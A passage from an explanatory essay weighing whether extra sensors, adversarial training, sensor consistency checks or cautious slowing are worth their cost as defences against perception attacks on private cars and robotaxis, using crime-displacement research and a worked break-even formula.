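A 2011 review by Catherine Phillips seems to contradict this. She found some displacement in 63 per cent of the cases she studied, and argued that criminologists had become too relaxed about it. Part of the gap may arise because Guerette and Bowers counted observations, with nearly six for each evaluation. If each observation had an independent 26 per cent chance of showing displacement, about 80 per cent of the evaluations would show it at least once. Most projects can therefore show some displacement even when most observations show none.

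Whether it occurs also matters less than how much of the benefit it cancels. Bowers and Shane Johnson, one of the authors of the scoping study, devised a measure for this called the weighted displacement quotient. It compares a treated area and the zone around it with a larger control area:

quotient = change in (surrounding zone ÷ control) ÷ change in (treated area ÷ control)

Suppose burglaries on a housing estate fall from 200 to 120 after the council fits better locks, while burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 100 to 110 and those in the rest of the city stay at 1,000. The ratio of burglaries in the surrounding streets to those in the rest of the city rises by 0.01, and the same ratio for the estate falls by 0.08. Dividing the first change by the second gives a quotient of −0.125, which means that displacement has cancelled an eighth of the gain. A positive quotient would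 mean that burglary fell in the surrounding streets too, and a quotient below −1 would mean that the locks had made matters worse overall.

Nobody can calculate how much limiting reliance on cameras reduces attacks on perception, because there are no counts of these attacks from before or after any change of sensors. An attack that makes a car brake may look exactly like phantom braking, so even a careful company could miss it.

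Some of the reasoning behind the burglary results probably carries over. Burglars tend to work in places they know, with methods they know, and many give up when an easy opportunity disappears. A bored teenager with a printed picture might give up in the same way. But a vandal who wants to stop a driverless car can do it more easily by putting a cone in front of it. The Denver case shows what displaced vandals could do instead, though it isn't evidence of displacement, since nothing suggests the man tried anything subtler first.

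Distance protects cars from these attacks less than it protects houses from burglary. A burglar who wants an unprotected house may have to travel to another district, but an attacker beside a busy road has a new target every few seconds. If he only wants some automated car to brake, he can wait for a model without lidar. A closer comparison is the British thieves who turned to older cars without steering locks.

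Somebody with a grudge against one company can't switch to other cars, so they would have to change methods. Organised crime may be the better comparison here. When the Dutch authorities restricted the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs, producers replaced them with others, according to research by Matthijs Vijlbrief at the Dutch national crime squad. A skilled group that wanted to discredit a robotaxi company might likewise turn to spoofing its lidar. Fewer people could do that, but they would also be the least likely to give up.

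### A break-even formula

For one vehicle and one year, let *a* be the number of attacks expected, Δ*s* the fall in the share that succeed, and *H* the average harm from a successful attack. Let *B* be the value of the accidents that the extra sensor avoids, *C* its added cost, and *F* the harm from new false alarms. The sensor is worth having if

*a* × Δ*s* × *H* + *B* > *C* + *F*

Rearranging this gives the number of attacks at which the sensor just pays for itself:

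*a*₀ = (*C* + *F* − *B*) ÷ (Δ*s* × *H*)

If *B* is larger than *C* and *F* together, *a*₀ is negative and the sensor pays for itself without any attackers.

If a share *d* of the successful attacks that the sensor prevents is displaced to other people, the public gains only (1 − *d*) of the first term, while the car's owner gains all of it. If the sensor also reduces successful attacks on other people, *d* is negative and the public gains more than the owner.

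All the dollar amounts in the table are invented to show how the formula works, except the $200 price of a simple lidar. The private car has one such lidar, and fitting, wiring and computing cost another $400. The $600 total comes to $50 a year over 12 years, and repairs and calibration add $30 a year. Crashes are assumed to cost $1,000 per car a year, and the lidar is assumed to prevent 5 per cent of them.

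The robotaxi belongs to a fleet about the size of Waymo's, with 4,000 cars that drive 4 million miles a week, so each car covers about 50,000 miles a year. Its extra lidars and radars cost $8,000 over five years, plus $1,400 a year for upkeep and computing. These sensors also cause ten more needless stops a year, at $20 each. Without them, the car would have one injury crash per million miles, each costing $200,000, and the sensors prevent a fifth of those crashes.

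| Per vehicle and year | Private car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost, *C* | $80 | $3,000 |
| Harm from new false alarms, *F* | $5 | $200 |
| Accidents avoided, *B* | $50 | $2,000 |
| Fall in attack success, Δ*s* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm per successful attack, *H* | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Break-even attacks per vehicle, *a*₀ | 0.0035 | 0.024 |
| Break-even attacks in total | 3,500 a year on a million cars | 96 a year on 4,000 cars |

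#### The private car

The record contains no evidence of anything like 3,500 attacks a year on the perception systems of a million private cars. If there were one attack a year, the first term of the formula would be worth one cent per car, and if there were a hundred, it would be worth a dollar.

The share of accidents prevented, which is unknown, matters far more. If the lidar prevented 9 per cent of crash costs instead of 5, *B* would be $90 and would cover the $85 of costs even with no attackers. If it prevented only 2 per cent, the owner would lose $65 a year, and resisting any believable number of attacks would not make up for that. Resistance to attack is therefore hardly a reason for a private buyer to pay for lidar, though it may be a welcome extra.

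#### The robotaxi fleet

By contrast, one person could carry out 96 attacks a year. The man who egged cars in Denver was responsible for 30 incidents in about 12 weeks, a rate of 130 a year. If someone deceived cars at that rate, the extra sensors would pay for themselves on these figures.

But they would do so only if the harm per successful attack averaged $100,000, and nobody has the data to support that figure or a very different one. If the average is $2,000, because a typical success causes a cancelled trip and a fright, the break-even point is 4,800 attacks a year. If the average is $10 million, because one in every few successes kills somebody and the authorities suspend the service, one attack a year is enough. The answer for the fleet therefore depends mostly on *a* × *H*, the total harm that attackers would try to do, which is much more uncertain than the price of sensors.

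The company can avoid this problem if the sensors prevent enough accidents, which on these figures means 32 per cent of injury crashes instead of 20. A company could use its own recordings to estimate what share the sensors would prevent, but not how many people will want to attack it next year.

Both examples assume the extra sensors halve the success rate, but under the "either" rule, Δ*s* is zero for a printed pedestrian, the attack Chakraborty and Chen rank highest. The owner then pays the full price of the sensors and gains no protection against that attack. Choosing the rule costs almost nothing compared with buying the sensors.

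The formula also uses average harm, which suits private cars better than fleets. An attack that works on one car in a fleet may work on all of them within days. A company that could survive a hundred $100,000 losses spread over time might not survive them all in a single week, and could reasonably pay more than the calculated amount to avoid them.

### Measures that cost less than a sensor

A manufacturer can make the vision software itself harder to fool. In the usual method, called adversarial training, engineers design attacks against the current network, add the attacked images to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain. They repeat the process because the new network has different weaknesses. The manufacturer can send the same improved software to every car, so it doesn't pay for the work separately for each one. If the work costs $2 million a year for a million cars,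 that is $2 per car per year.

Even $2 per car a year is hard to justify by preventing attacks alone. If the retrained software lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points and each successful attack costs $20,000, a fleet of a million cars would have to face 500 attacks a year to break even. Networks trained this way also often become slightly less accurate on ordinary images, which may cause more crashes. If crashes cost $1,000 per car a year, a 0.2 per cent increase in crashes would add another $2. A manufacturer therefore has to check that the hardened network drives at least as well as the old one when nobody is attacking it.

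Hardening also tends to work best on attacks like those in the training data. It gave only partial protection even against the altered objects that Cao and colleagues used for retraining. A different network design or a separate check like GhostBusters may give more protection. A printed image that looks just like a pedestrian is harder to defend against, because the network has to learn to reject something it has correctly recognised.

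Another inexpensive measure is to compare readings the car already has. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommends checking each measurement against others that have a known relationship to it, as power grid operators do. Software predicts each instrument's reading from the others, and a large residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings, indicates a fault or an attack. For instance, a pedestrian 40 metres away should look about a fifth taller to the camera after the car has driven 7 metres towards them, and the car can measure that distance from its wheels, independently of the camera.

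Checking whether related measurements agree exposes an image that somebody is moving or resizing by hand, but not a poster fixed beside the road, which grows in the picture exactly as a person would. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that the approach is not foolproof. In general, if an attack changes all the related measurements consistently, there is no discrepancy to detect.

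The car can also slow down when a reading is doubtful, instead of ignoring it or braking hard. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h removes 36 per cent of the car's kinetic energy and shortens a hard stop from about 14 metres to 9. If the doubt lasts ten seconds, the trip takes two seconds longer. An attacker who hoped to cause an emergency stop only slows the car slightly, so the rule reduces what the attacker gains as well as the harm. Much the same reasoning supports a cap on how far one sign can raise a car's speed.

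A rule that slows the car when its software is uncertain doesn't help if the camera network is wrong with high confidence, as when it misses a disguised van. The rule is therefore most useful with a second source of information, such as a map to check speed limits, motion between frames to detect projected figures, or a radar the car already has.

These measures act on different parts of the formula than an extra sensor does. Hardening lowers the share of attacks that succeed, while slowing down lowers the harm from each success, including successes by methods nobody has thought of yet. Meyer, Elvik and Johnsson (2021), in *Risk analysis for forecasting cyberattacks against connected and autonomous vehicles*, argue for more work on reducing harm. They examined six scenarios, from joyriding to the paralysis of a whole transport system, and concluded that it may be impossible to eliminate such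 attacks. They recommend protecting occupants in a crash and making disabled vehicles easier to move out of the way. A quick way to move a stopped robotaxi would help whether the cause was a projected pedestrian, a false lidar wall, a power cut or, as in Denver, a real cone in front of a car whose sensors are working properly.
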